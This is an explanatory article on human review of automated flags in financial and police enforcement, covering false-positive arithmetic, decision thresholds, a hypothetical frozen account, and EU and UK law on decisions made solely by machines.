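# Human review of AI-assisted enforcement: asset freezes, public attribution and criminal charges

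## From an automated flag to an enforcement action

Enforcement means finding people who have broken the law, establishing what they did and acting against them. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for a US government advisory body, defines regulatory enforcement as detecting, investigating and prosecuting breaches of the laws that an agency administers. Software now does much of the detecting. It checks customers' payments for large banks, photographs for police forces, and company filings and trades for the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

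Such software produces a flag, an output that marks a person, account, transaction or image for attention. A flag has no consequences for the person it marks until people or other programs act on it. A bank may place a hold, which stops a transaction or a sum for minutes or a few days while someone examines it. A court or an agency may impose a freeze, a longer bar on using an account or asset that leaves ownership unchanged. A government may make a public attribution, an official statement that a named state, group or person carried out an act. Police may make an arrest, taking the person into custody, and a prosecutor may bring a charge, the formal accusation that opens a criminal case.

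There may be a review threshold between the flag and an enforcement action, a point beyond which nobody may take a further step until a person has examined the case. People disagree about where the threshold should be and what counts as examining a case. Proper human review requires someone with the evidence, time, competence and authority to reject the machine's output. Karanicolas warns that review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. Review is nominal when the person who signs off in practice cannot or does not reject the output.

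### How software produces a flag

The oldest transaction-monitoring programs apply written rules. Typical examples appear in the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US examiners use to check whether banks comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering. One rule flags cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, just under the threshold for mandatory reporting. Another flags smaller sums, such as $3,000 at a time, that add up to $30,000 within 15 days. Adaptive systems compare an account with its own history or with similar customers, and flag departures from the pattern.

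Developers train machine-learning models on past accounts that staff have labelled fraudulent or clean. The model then gives each new account a score, often between 0 and 1. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the accounts that score 0.8 will deserve the "fraud" label. But if that label records only that the bank reported the customer, the score predicts reporting, and a court may never have found a crime in any of the past cases.

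A face-matching program converts each photograph into a long list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same person usually give similar lists. The similarity score measures how close two lists are. Checking a traveller against a passport photograph takes one comparison. In a police search, the program compares an image, perhaps a still from a shop camera, with every picture in a database and returns a ranked list of candidates. Unless the operator has set a minimum score, someone will be at the top of that list even if the person in the image is not in the database. Each vendor uses its own scale, and bad light or an odd angle shifts the score, so a score of 0.92 does not mean a 92% chance that the two pictures show the same person.

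Other tools flag people by association. A fraud team may connect two accounts because the same phone has logged in to both, though siblings share phones and people sell them. With Bitcoin, analysts commonly assume that addresses that jointly fund a transaction have a single owner, since spending from each requires its own secret key. Some privacy services combine strangers' payments in one transaction to defeat that assumption. Uncertainty also grows with each link in a chain of associations. If each of five links has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

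Investigators usually use language models later, to summarise long case files. The model generates text that is statistically likely given the file. It can omit the one line that clears the suspect or present an allegation as fact, and it gives no score that might warn the reader. Such output can be used beyond the investigation. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* describes police software that organises large datasets into a "knowledge graph", a map of connected data, which may inform the prosecution's file and even be presented in court as evidence.

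None of this measures guilt. The outputs express similarity or statistical risk, and a person can resemble a fraudster's photograph, or have a fraudster's spending pattern, for perfectly innocent reasons. A flag on someone who has not done what it suggests is a false positive. Precision is the share of flags that are correct:

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

If a program raises 1,000 flags and 50 are correct, its precision is 5% and the other 950 flags are false positives. Even an accurate program can have low precision when the offence is rare, because the innocent greatly outnumber the guilty.

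### One account, stage by stage

Colin Marsh, a hypothetical plasterer, receives £18,400 in his British bank account from a company he has never dealt with. Forty minutes later, he tries to send £15,000 to someone he has never paid before. Fraudsters may have tricked the company into paying an invoice to Marsh's account, and he may be passing the money on for a fee. Or the company may be a dealer that bought his old van, and he is paying for a newer one.

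**Detection.** The bank's monitoring program gives the payment a high risk score and holds it. No one has reviewed it yet. Marsh sees that his payment is pending and may also see a line about security checks.

**Triage.** The flag on Marsh joins a queue without his knowledge. The bank sorts the queue so that its limited staff first review the largest sums, the highest scores or the money most likely to disappear. A bank short of staff can shrink the queue by making its software less sensitive, but the FFIEC manual warns banks not to tailor the volume of alerts solely to their existing staffing.

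**Investigation.** An analyst now compares the payment with what the bank knows about Marsh and his trade. The US manual treats an alert as only a prompt to investigate, since a house sale, an inheritance or a gift can set one off. The 30-day deadline for reporting a customer starts only after someone has reviewed the activity and found it suspicious. Establishing that a crime took place is the job of the police, not the bank. A designated person or committee decides whether to report, a decision the FFIEC calls "an inherently subjective judgment".

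Phoning the customer about the van might settle everything. It is the easiest way to catch a false positive, but it carries a legal risk for the analyst, who has to choose her words. American banks are not allowed to tell a customer that they have reported him, and in Britain "tipping off" can be a criminal offence. According to the National Crime Agency's *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025), the official guidance for those who report, the authorities give no protection to firms worried that asking a client to explain a payment would count as tipping off.

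If suspicion remains, the bank files a suspicious activity report. British firms and other bodies filed 866,616 of these in the year to March 2025, more than four-fifths of them from the banking sector, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, received 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Both figures exclude alerts that staff dismissed as harmless, so the number of flags is presumably much larger.

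It is harder to say how many of the reports were right. FinCEN records that in the same year the FBI arrested 5,957 people with some tie to bank reports, and that 2,795 such people were convicted. Dividing one number by another would not give an accuracy rate, because most of the people convicted in a given year were not reported by banks in that year, and the figures include routine reports of large cash transactions. A report is also often background to a case that began elsewhere. Of the investigations that the US tax authority's criminal branch opened, 88.6% had a bank filing on the main subject, but only 11.7% originated from one.

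**Interim measure.** The bank could now commit an offence by moving money it suspects is criminal. It can ask the UK Financial Intelligence Unit, part of the National Crime Agency, for a "defence against money laundering", which protects it from prosecution for one specified payment. The unit has seven working days to answer, and in its view all the money in the account must stay frozen meanwhile. This is a long hold in the terms used above. If the unit does not reply in that time, the law treats the bank as having consent. If the unit refuses, a further period of 31 calendar days begins, which a court can extend. The National Crime Agency says it can refuse only where an investigation could lead to a court order over the money.

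Firms made 57,666 such requests in 2024–25, about one for every fifteen reports. CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), a legal regulator's digest of the official figures, gives the average decision time as 2.8 days.

During those weeks the police can apply for an account freezing order. Under the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, an officer needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the money came from unlawful conduct or is intended for it. The sum must be at least £1,000, and an inspector or an officer of equivalent seniority must make or authorise the application. A magistrates' court then decides whether to grant the order, which can last up to two years. In *The test for making an Account Freezing Order*, the barrister Hone (2021) calls the test "relatively low" and thinks account holders will rarely be able to challenge the investigator's suspicion itself. He advises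 checking whether the investigator had the right authority and approval.

The court may hear the application without telling Marsh if notifying him would hinder recovery of the money. This usually happens, according to a note by the law firm EMM Legal, *POCA orders appropriate forum for challenging account freezing orders*. He may therefore go about six weeks with a blocked account before anyone officially tells him why. Once the court makes the order, he must receive notice of it. He can then ask the court at any time to vary the order or set it aside, or to release money for living expenses or his business.

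The procedure does catch fraud. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Reporter Booklet* (2025) describes a case in which a firm wanted to close a customer's account and pay out the balance. The intelligence unit refused, investigators traced the money to an invoice fraud, and a freezing order on more than £30,000 allowed the defrauded business to get its money back. When they were flagged, that account and the van seller's might have looked much the same.

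**Formal decision.** The police may next try to take the money permanently. A court can order forfeiture without Marsh being prosecuted or convicted, if it is satisfied that the money came from unlawful conduct or is intended for use in it. Officers can also serve a forfeiture notice, which forfeits the money without a hearing unless someone objects in time. Charging Marsh with a crime is a separate decision, and if he were charged, his lawyers would expect to see the evidence against him.

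**Appeal.** The *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* gives Marsh 30 days to appeal to the Crown Court against a forfeiture order. If a company was defrauded, it can claim its money. If the van does explain the money and the police drop the matter after eight months, Marsh gets the use of his money back. He can claim compensation for those months only if he proves that the freeze caused him loss and the court finds the circumstances exceptional.

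### How much evidence each step demands

The bank, police, prosecutor and court each decide a different question about Marsh, and the law sets a different standard for each. In the United States, an arrest or a warrant requires probable cause, meaning facts that make it reasonably likely that the person committed the offence. English law sets a somewhat lower standard for an arrest and a rather higher one for a charge.

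| Step | England and Wales | United States (federal) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank reports a customer | Suspicion, or reasonable grounds for it | Suspicion, or reason to suspect |
| Court freezes or seizes money | Reasonable grounds for suspecting | Probable cause |
| Police make an arrest | Reasonable grounds for suspecting | Probable cause |
| Prosecutor brings a charge | Realistic prospect of conviction | At least probable cause |
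| Court forfeits money without a conviction | More likely than not | More likely than not |
| Court convicts | Beyond reasonable doubt | Beyond reasonable doubt |

Courts do not generally attach percentages to suspicion or probable cause, and no score translates directly into one of these legal standards. To meet a higher standard, a case needs corroboration, meaning evidence for the same conclusion that does not derive from the machine's output. A complaint from the company that paid Marsh would be corroboration. A second program that scores the same payment would add very little, even if it gave a high score, because it starts from the same facts.

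The standard of proof does not closely match the size of the harm. In England, a two-year freeze requires only reasonable suspicion, while a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt even if it ends in a small fine. The legal justification is that a freeze is provisional. It does not permanently change who owns the money, but its effects on everything that depends on the money are harder to reverse.

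### When a decision is high-consequence

A blocked business account can leave wages unpaid, which is more serious than the irritation of a declined card payment. The National Crime Agency gives banks instructions for dealing with customers who say their company will collapse without the money, or who threaten to harm themselves.

A decision is also more serious if nobody can fully undo it. A bank can release a held payment within the hour. A court can lift a freeze, but it cannot restore the contract that Marsh lost in the meantime. A government that withdraws a public accusation may not reach everyone who heard it. An arrest that a neighbour or an employer has seen cannot be fully undone either.

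Another question is whether the person can respond before the action or only afterwards. Marsh could have explained the van in two minutes, but the rules kept him from hearing about the suspicion because a real fraudster, given the same warning, would have emptied the account.

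## Where automation should stop: error, reversibility and speed

When an offence is rare, most flags for it are wrong. A step that would seriously harm an innocent person should be taken only if the flag is very likely to be right. Human review can raise that likelihood because a person can find information the software did not have. Serious steps should therefore wait for review, but a mild and reversible step may come first if waiting would defeat its purpose. Any of these premises can fail in a particular setting, and the threshold for requiring review should then move.

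### Why most flags for rare offences are wrong

Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 (0.1%) belong to criminals. Its software flags 90% of the criminal accounts and 1% of the innocent ones. A vendor could fairly advertise this software as 99% accurate, since it classifies about 99% of all accounts correctly. But it flags 900 criminal accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is only 8.3%. For every criminal it flags, it also flags about eleven innocent customers like Colin Marsh, the plasterer who had sold his van.

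Catching more criminals would barely raise the program's precision, which would be only 9.1% even if it caught all 1,000. Precision depends much more on the number of false positives and on the share of accounts in the pool that are criminal. The same program would have a precision of 47.6% in a pool where 1% of accounts were criminal. This is one reason to trust a flag on an associate of a known fraudster more than a flag from a sweep of every customer.

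Now suppose that a reviewer examines every flag, rejects 80% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the correct ones.

| | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| After one review | 810 | 1,998 | 28.8% |

Review more than triples precision, but most of the flags that remain are still wrong. It also lets 90 more criminals go, in addition to the 100 the software missed. At twenty minutes a case, the review takes about 3,600 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for two people.

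The 80% is an assumption, and it may be too high because reviewers tend to follow the software's output, a tendency called automation bias. A reviewer who kept every correct flag but rejected only 5% of the false ones would raise precision from 8.3% to 8.7%. To do much better, she needs information the software lacked, such as the van's paperwork, because the score and the transactions that produced it are of little help.

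### How sure is sure enough

A precision of 8.3% sounds hopeless, but whether it is too low depends on what the bank does next. Let p be the chance that a flag is right, B the harm that the bank prevents by acting on a correct flag, and H the harm that it does by acting on a false one. Acting brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The benefit is larger when

p > H ÷ (H + B)

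The formula comes from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives it from the work of the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who wanted to know how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it without further tests. In their setting, B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give a legal version, Kaplan's formula, in which H is the harm of convicting an innocent person and B is the harm of acquitting a guilty one. Someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

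For the invented bank, assume that B is 1. A short hold on an innocent customer's payment is a nuisance, so H might be 0.05. The hold is then justified if p is at least 4.8%, and the software's flags, at 8.3%, are good enough. If a freeze lasts for months, an innocent person can lose a business or a home. If H is 2, the freeze is justified only if p is at least 66.7%. The flags fall far short of that threshold, and they still miss it after the review. Even a second reviewer, equally good and independent of the first, would raise precision only to about 65%.

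In total, freezing every flagged account would prevent 900 units of harm and cause 19,980. Freezing only those that survive the review would prevent 810 and cause 3,996, which is still worse than doing nothing. Holding the payments on every flagged account would prevent up to 900 units and cause about 500.

On these figures, the software flags about 9 criminals for every 100 innocent people, so an automatic step does more good than harm only if the harm to each innocent person is less than about 9% of the harm prevented by acting against each criminal. After one review, there are about 41 criminals for every 100 innocent people, so the limit rises to about 41%, and harsher steps need further evidence.

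Nobody has measured H and B for real freezes, so the conclusion depends on guesses about both. If English courts, which require reasonable grounds for suspicion, were right in 28.8% of their freezes, those freezes would make sense only if a wrongful one did less than half the harm that a rightful one prevented. That seems plausible when the freeze covers £1,000 in a spare savings account, but much less so when it covers a working business's only account.

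The medical analogy is also imperfect because the harm and benefit of a freeze fall on different people. A patient receives both the harm and the benefit of a treatment, so it is natural to let the patient weigh them, and Djulbegovic and colleagues adapt the formula for patients who care more about one than the other. When a bank freezes Marsh's account, he suffers the harm and the defrauded company gets the benefit. Many people think harm the authorities do to an innocent person should count for more than an equal loss they fail to prevent. Counting it double would raise the threshold for a freeze from 66.7% to 80%.

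Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against double counting. Their formula fails when the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent is already part of the definition of the disease. A bank can similarly count one uncertainty twice if its score already estimates the chance that money will be lost and staff then reduce B because the money might not be lost even if the bank does nothing.

### Letting the software abstain

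So far the bank has had two choices for each flag, to act or not to act. Computer scientists have long studied a third, called a reject option, in which the software leaves the case unclassified. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, describes models that abstain when they are likely to be wrong, so that a human expert can take over.

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C. K. Chow in 1957. The standard form, still known as Chow's rule, is to abstain whenever the most likely answer is not likely enough. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes. If every mistake carries a penalty of 1 and every referral a penalty of c, the program should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answer no when it is below c, and refer everything in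 between. If c is 0.2, the program refers cases where that probability is between 20% and 80%.

In enforcement, the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm. Suppose for simplicity that the reviewer is always right and that each review adds a loss of c. Dismissing a flag then has an expected loss of p × B, and acting on it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × H. Review has the lowest expected loss when p lies between c ÷ B and 1 − c ÷ H. For a freeze with a B of 1, an H of 2 and a c of 0.05, that range runs from 5% to 97.5%. The invented bank's flags fall inside it, near the bottom. Doctors use a similar pair of cut-offs. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), also by Pauker and Kassirer, derives one probability below which a doctor should neither test nor treat and another above which the doctor should treat without testing.

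Chow's rule is optimal only if the program's probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. A program that reports a probability of 98% when the true probability is 80% will freeze accounts that it should have referred.

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two situations in which a model should abstain, and each calls for a different check. In the first, ambiguity, cases that belong in different categories look alike in the data. For example, training on more accounts would not separate Marsh from a man passing on stolen money, because the data don't include the decisive fact, the sale of the van. In the second, novelty, a case differs from everything in the training set. A customer in an unusual but lawful trade may get a high score simply because the training set included no one like him. A separate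 filter that compares each new case with the training data can catch novelty but generally cannot detect ambiguity.

These figures also pose a problem for anyone who wants a firm rule that a person must decide, because above 97.5% the software should freeze the account without human review. Reasoning from costs supports human decisions only within a range of probabilities, and a sufficiently accurate program could produce probabilities outside that range.

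### Hold, decision, court

At the hypothetical bank's precision, the calculation supports a staged procedure. The software may place a hold without human approval, because a hold requires a precision of only 4.8%. The hold keeps the money in place while a person examines the case and either releases the money or asks a court for a freeze. The court decides using evidence beyond the flag. Each stage can do more harm to an innocent person than the one before, so it requires better evidence.

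For 66.7% of the flags that pass court review to be correct, a reviewer who started from the software's flags alone and kept 90% of the correct ones would have to reject 96% of the false ones. Reading transaction records more carefully is unlikely to achieve that, but a single corroborating document, such as a complaint from the company that lost the money, could. A judge can refuse to proceed without such evidence and has no stake in the investigator's case.

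*Optimal Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2017) analyzes legal proceedings that run in stages. It treats continuing a case as a way to get more information, at a burden to both the defendant and the government. It also takes into account that the prospect of sanctions deters harmful acts and discourages useful ones. Kaplow finds that the best rule for an early stage differs in kind from the rule for final liability. A bank setting a standard for holds therefore has to consider what the next stage is likely to reveal, and cannot simply relax the standard for a conviction.

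This matters for automatic holds because the calculation above, which gave the hold a B of 1, assumed that someone would use the time to separate launderers from van sellers. If the reviewer releases everything without checking, or the hold lapses, it prevents almost nothing and its B falls towards zero. An automatic hold is therefore hard to justify without a real review. The discouraging effect applies here too, since a plasterer whose account was locked when he sold one van may ask for cash for the next.

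The European Court of Justice set a stricter rule in 2017, when it examined a proposed agreement to send airline passengers' data to Canada for automated security screening. According to an analysis of AI in asylum systems by Chatham House, the London policy institute, the court said that a person must individually re-examine any positive result before a measure adversely affects the passenger. The court made no allowance for a mild automatic step before that review. However, the data was for screening people in advance, and officials who have time to review a result have less need for an automatic hold.

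### Hard cases

Some money leaves within minutes and may pass through three other accounts before a bank's analyst opens the file. In the formula, waiting reduces B. Suppose an hour in the queue cuts B from 1 to 0.1. Justifying a hold would then require a p of 33% rather than 4.8%, so even a review that raised p to 28.8% would not be enough. Requiring human review before every hold would therefore mean giving up on the fastest frauds.

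This is a good argument for automatic holds, but not for automatic freezes. Once a hold has stopped the payment, the reason to hurry is gone. An official who says there was no time to review a freeze should have to explain why a hold would not have been enough.

A hold can also ruin a small firm. The H of 0.05 is an average, which can hide a few very harmful holds. Suppose that 99 of every 100 holds each cause a harm of 0.02 to an innocent customer, while the hundredth falls on a small company's payday and causes a harm of 3. The average is still about 0.05, so the policy as a whole passes, but the required probability of a crime for the hold on the small company is 75%. The program's score doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only the chance of a crime, not the damage a mistaken hold would do.

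Banks can estimate some of that damage. They know which accounts pay wages and how much money would remain if they held only the suspect sum. They could hold less of the balance, or have a person look first when the account is a firm's only one. If a hold does an innocent customer 0.05 units of harm each day, an unreviewed flag with a precision of 8.3% justifies the hold for a little under two days. After one review, the hold could last about eight days. Making holds expire unless someone renews them would enforce these limits.

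The hardest case for the staged model is a small step repeated a million times. An extra identity check or a day's delay hardly harms anyone, so by the argument so far software may impose it freely. Volume alone does not change the calculation, since a million repetitions multiply the benefits and the harms equally. But three things tend to go wrong. First, people round a very small H down to zero. Second, they assume that errors fall at random. If 1% of innocent customers were flagged each month by pure chance, about 11% would be falsely flagged at least once in a year, and very few would be flagged several times. A program that reacts to irregular cash income will instead flag the same people every month, such as a plasterer who is paid in cash. Third, steps that take little effort are used more often. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that relying only on machines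 makes each further use of state power easier, so requiring a human decision adds friction. Whether friction is desirable depends on the activity. Huq's example is the use of lethal drones, where a human role might keep the number of strikes down.

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) describes a related problem with the older, rule-based software that American agencies used to decide on welfare benefits. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against the errors it would prevent to decide how much procedure a person is owed. Having an expert examine a program is expensive and rarely looks worthwhile for one claimant's case. But if the expert finds a fault, fixing it may correct thousands of other decisions, and Citron argues that courts should count those too.

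Citron's example is Colorado's benefits system, in which a programming error apparently imposed unlawful income and asset limits on breast cancer patients. An official who checked a resulting refusal of benefits against the software's rules would have found nothing wrong. Citron therefore wants agencies to test the software on hypothetical cases written by independent experts, before launch and whenever policy changes. She also wants audit trails that record the facts and rules behind every small decision.

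A Dutch court has moved partway in this direction. According to Chatham House, it found that a tool for selecting welfare recipients for fraud investigations violated their right to privacy because outsiders could not verify how it worked. The government's argument that people made the final decisions did not change the ruling. The staged model should therefore require review of the individual case for serious steps and regular review of the program for minor automatic ones.

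### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Several writers think a person should still decide whether to freeze an account or convict someone, even if a program becomes so accurate that checking its flags for errors is no longer worthwhile. Their reasons have little to do with error.

One ground for limiting automation is the duty to give reasons. Marsh can answer the statement "you passed on money stolen from this company" by producing the van's paperwork, but a score of 0.98 contains no specific claim for him to answer. Citron would require hearing officers who rely on a computer's decision to explain in detail which of its findings they used. She would also keep software out of decisions that call for discretion, because programmers must fix its rules in advance and cannot anticipate every extenuating circumstance. She reads a statute saying that an official "may" act as a sign that the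 legislature wanted a person to judge the particular case.

A human signature on a ruling does not guarantee that a human weighed the evidence. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have an AI tool draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals from the hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee would read each draft and either sign or revise it, and the state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee may be able to check in five minutes that a draft is plausible, but probably could not also weigh the evidence from the hearing. The claimant might then receive a page of reasons even though nobody had actually decided the case.

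*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right, modelled on due process, to contest AI decisions after they are made. That could be sufficient for a held payment, but it would do less for someone whose employer has already seen them arrested.

A second reason is accountability. A superior can question or overrule the official who signed an order, and voters can remove the politician who appointed her. Citron argues that automation prevents this, because programmers alter policy when they translate it into code, usually by accident, and neither agency heads nor courts can see the change. Adding a reviewer restores accountability only if she has a real choice. If she has five minutes and a manager counting her files, her signature mostly just determines who gets blamed.

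Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, look for a reason to keep human judgment even if software were perfect. They accept that people can now catch some disastrous machine errors, but they expect this defence of human judgment to "wear thin" as the technology improves. They rely instead on role-reversibility, the principle that in a democracy those who make decisions should themselves be liable to the effects of those decisions. A juror judges knowing that he or she could one day be the defendant, which a machine could not be. On this view, courts will be ready for robot jurors when they have robot defendants. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that reversible roles allow for mercy, which they consider impossible to automate even in principle.

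Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters for the ends it serves, and that a system with AI judges might achieve those ends in some other way. We may need reversible roles only while judges are human. But in a later paper, *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects to AI judges on the ground that even a program that correctly predicted a good judge's ruling would reach it through correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts.

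The role-reversibility argument seems strongest where a decision condemns someone, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson take the criminal jury as their central case. Delaying a payment doesn't condemn anyone, so even if the argument is right about trials, it gives little reason to require a person to approve every hold.

Huq doubts that any of these grounds supports a general right to a human decision. Since people design, train and adjust every such program, he takes the right to mean human judgment at a particular moment, after the machine has classified someone. He finds no sufficient reason to require human judgment at that moment. Human minds are opaque too, so transparency does not separate people from machines. Regular audits might deal with excessive trust in computers better than individual complaints would. He also thinks scattered individuals with a procedural right are unlikely to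 reduce the power that these systems give to governments and companies. He tentatively proposes "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets his argument as a call for better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

Huq's scepticism has limits. He defends machine decisions for predictions made in large numbers from ample past data, such as whether a defendant will return for trial. He excludes decisions with a moral component and many of the matters that courts now settle at trial. These limits matter for freezes and charges, which largely concern what somebody has already done rather than what they will do.

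On such questions, Huq discusses the difference between evidence that depends on the truth of the particular case and evidence that would be the same either way. Marsh's payments would have looked identical whether he was laundering money or buying a van, but the company probably would not have complained if nobody had defrauded it. A state that punished people on the pattern of payments alone would catch honest van sellers along with launderers, and honesty would protect them less. Huq answers that deterrence is the state's concern and gives the individual no right, and that most official uses of machine learning are predictions. The second answer does not apply to criminal charges, which are accusations about the past. For charges and convictions, Huq's own exclusions have much the same effect as the right he rejects.

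### When the software judges better than the reviewer

If the program is better than the person, review may only add mistakes. Huq reports that on tasks both can perform, machine learning often produces fewer false positives and fewer missed cases than people do. He cites Flint, Michigan, as an example of what can happen when the public insists on human judgment. In 2018 the city gave up a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes and went back to human decisions, which found far fewer of them. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that people's flaws don't show that machines would decide better, because decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. That may be right, but it does not answer Huq's point about accuracy.

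Part of the answer is that a reviewer who can only reject flags filters the software's output rather than replacing the software. Suppose a poor reviewer rejects 40% of the invented bank's false flags and, by mistake, 20% of the correct ones. Working alone, she would be much worse than the program. Her review still raises precision from 8.3% to 10.7%, because she rejects a larger share of the false flags than of the correct ones. But she also rejects correct flags on 180 criminals, and whether the improvement justifies missing them depends again on H and B.

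Human review can block too many correct actions to be worthwhile. If a different program raises 10,000 flags, of which 9,900 are correct, the better reviewer from the first example rejects 80 of the 100 false flags but also 990 of the correct ones. Her review is worthwhile only if a wrongful action is more than twelve times as bad as a missed criminal. A freeze with an H of 2 doesn't meet that threshold, so the objection holds in that case. The bank would do better to let the software act and give the reviewer other work, or to let her overrule it only when she finds a new fact, such as a receipt for a van.

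Programs that search for rare offences will seldom be in that position. If 0.1% of accounts are criminal and the software catches 90% of them, 99% precision would require it to flag only about one innocent account in 110,000, whereas the hypothetical program flags one in 100. A bank would also have to demonstrate the 99% precision on cases that someone had confirmed by other means.

In a criminal trial, these figures justify a human check only if a wrongful conviction is more than twelve times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Someone who thinks it is ten times as bad would therefore drop the check. Anyone who would still want a jury must want it for something other than its error rate, so the arguments that matter are those about reasons, accountability and role-reversibility.

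## What the law counts as human review

A reviewer improves on the software only if she can find something it missed and act on it, but most legal rules use a different test. In Europe and Britain, data-protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The restrictions do not apply if a person took a meaningful part in the decision. No statute fixes how long that person must spend or how much of the file to read, so regulators and courts have had to work out what counts as meaningful involvement.

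### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers banks and most other organisations, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The article applies to old rule-based programs as well as machine learning.

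An organisation may still leave such a decision to a machine if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as something a law might authorise. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

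Police forces and prosecutors follow a separate text, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. Only a law can authorise exceptions, and it must give the person at least the right to human intervention.

These articles do not apply to a decision if a person takes a real part before it is made. A person can also review an automated decision afterwards, as a safeguard, when the customer complains. Neither article requires a person to look at every case before the bank or the police act, so a country could authorise automatic freezes by law and offer human review only on request.

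Nor does either article define "solely". The usual test comes from guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities issued jointly in 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the machine's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

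### When the score is already the decision

Often one firm calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a negative assessment of a loan applicant, whom the lender then refused. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

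The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in applicants' legal protection, because Article 22 would not cover the agency and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

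The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks. If a bank blocks nearly every account that scores above 0.9, the vendor's score would still be the decision even if an employee signed each block. This is an inference, because the case concerned loans, but the article's wording is not limited to them. The Law Enforcement Directive uses similar language, so a police force that bought risk scores might face the same argument.

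The judgment sets no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". A lender that follows the score almost every time clearly meets it, but one that departs from the score in one case out of five cannot tell from the ruling whether it does. One way to find out is to compare customers with the same score but different paperwork. If the lender treats them all alike, its decisions are based on the score.

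### What a reviewer of passenger data must do

The court described the reviewer's job in most detail in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a 2022 case about airline passengers. Under an EU directive, national units compare booking data with police databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The directive already required staff to review each match individually, by non-automated means, before passing it on. A Belgian human rights group challenged the scheme, and the court upheld it on strict conditions.

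The judges had figures showing that, in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found at least five out of every six people identified by the automated processing to be false matches. At most about 17% of the matches were therefore correct, so separating suspects from other travellers depended mostly on the human check.

In its 2017 opinion on passenger data for Canada, the court called for individual re-examination. In its 2022 ruling, it also set conditions for how staff carry this out. Member states must give staff clear rules and objective criteria for checking whether a match points to someone who may be involved in serious crime, and whether the match is discriminatory. Staff must document their review. If the reviewer's result differs from the program's, the authorities that receive the case should, where appropriate, prefer the reviewer's.

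The ruling also bars self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review, because the directive refers to criteria determined in advance. The judges were also concerned about opacity, since a reviewer has little to check if nobody can tell why a program picked out a passenger, and the passenger has little basis for a challenge in court. The ruling does not clearly forbid a model that engineers train once and then leave unchanged, because such a model does not rewrite its criteria, but the concern about opacity could apply to it just as well.

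### The AI Act: oversight of the system

The EU's AI Act adds duties for the makers and users of AI systems. Its bans have applied since February 2025. The European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), shows that an amendment postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems in listed areas, including law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Providers and users of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including some police systems, have until August 2030 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

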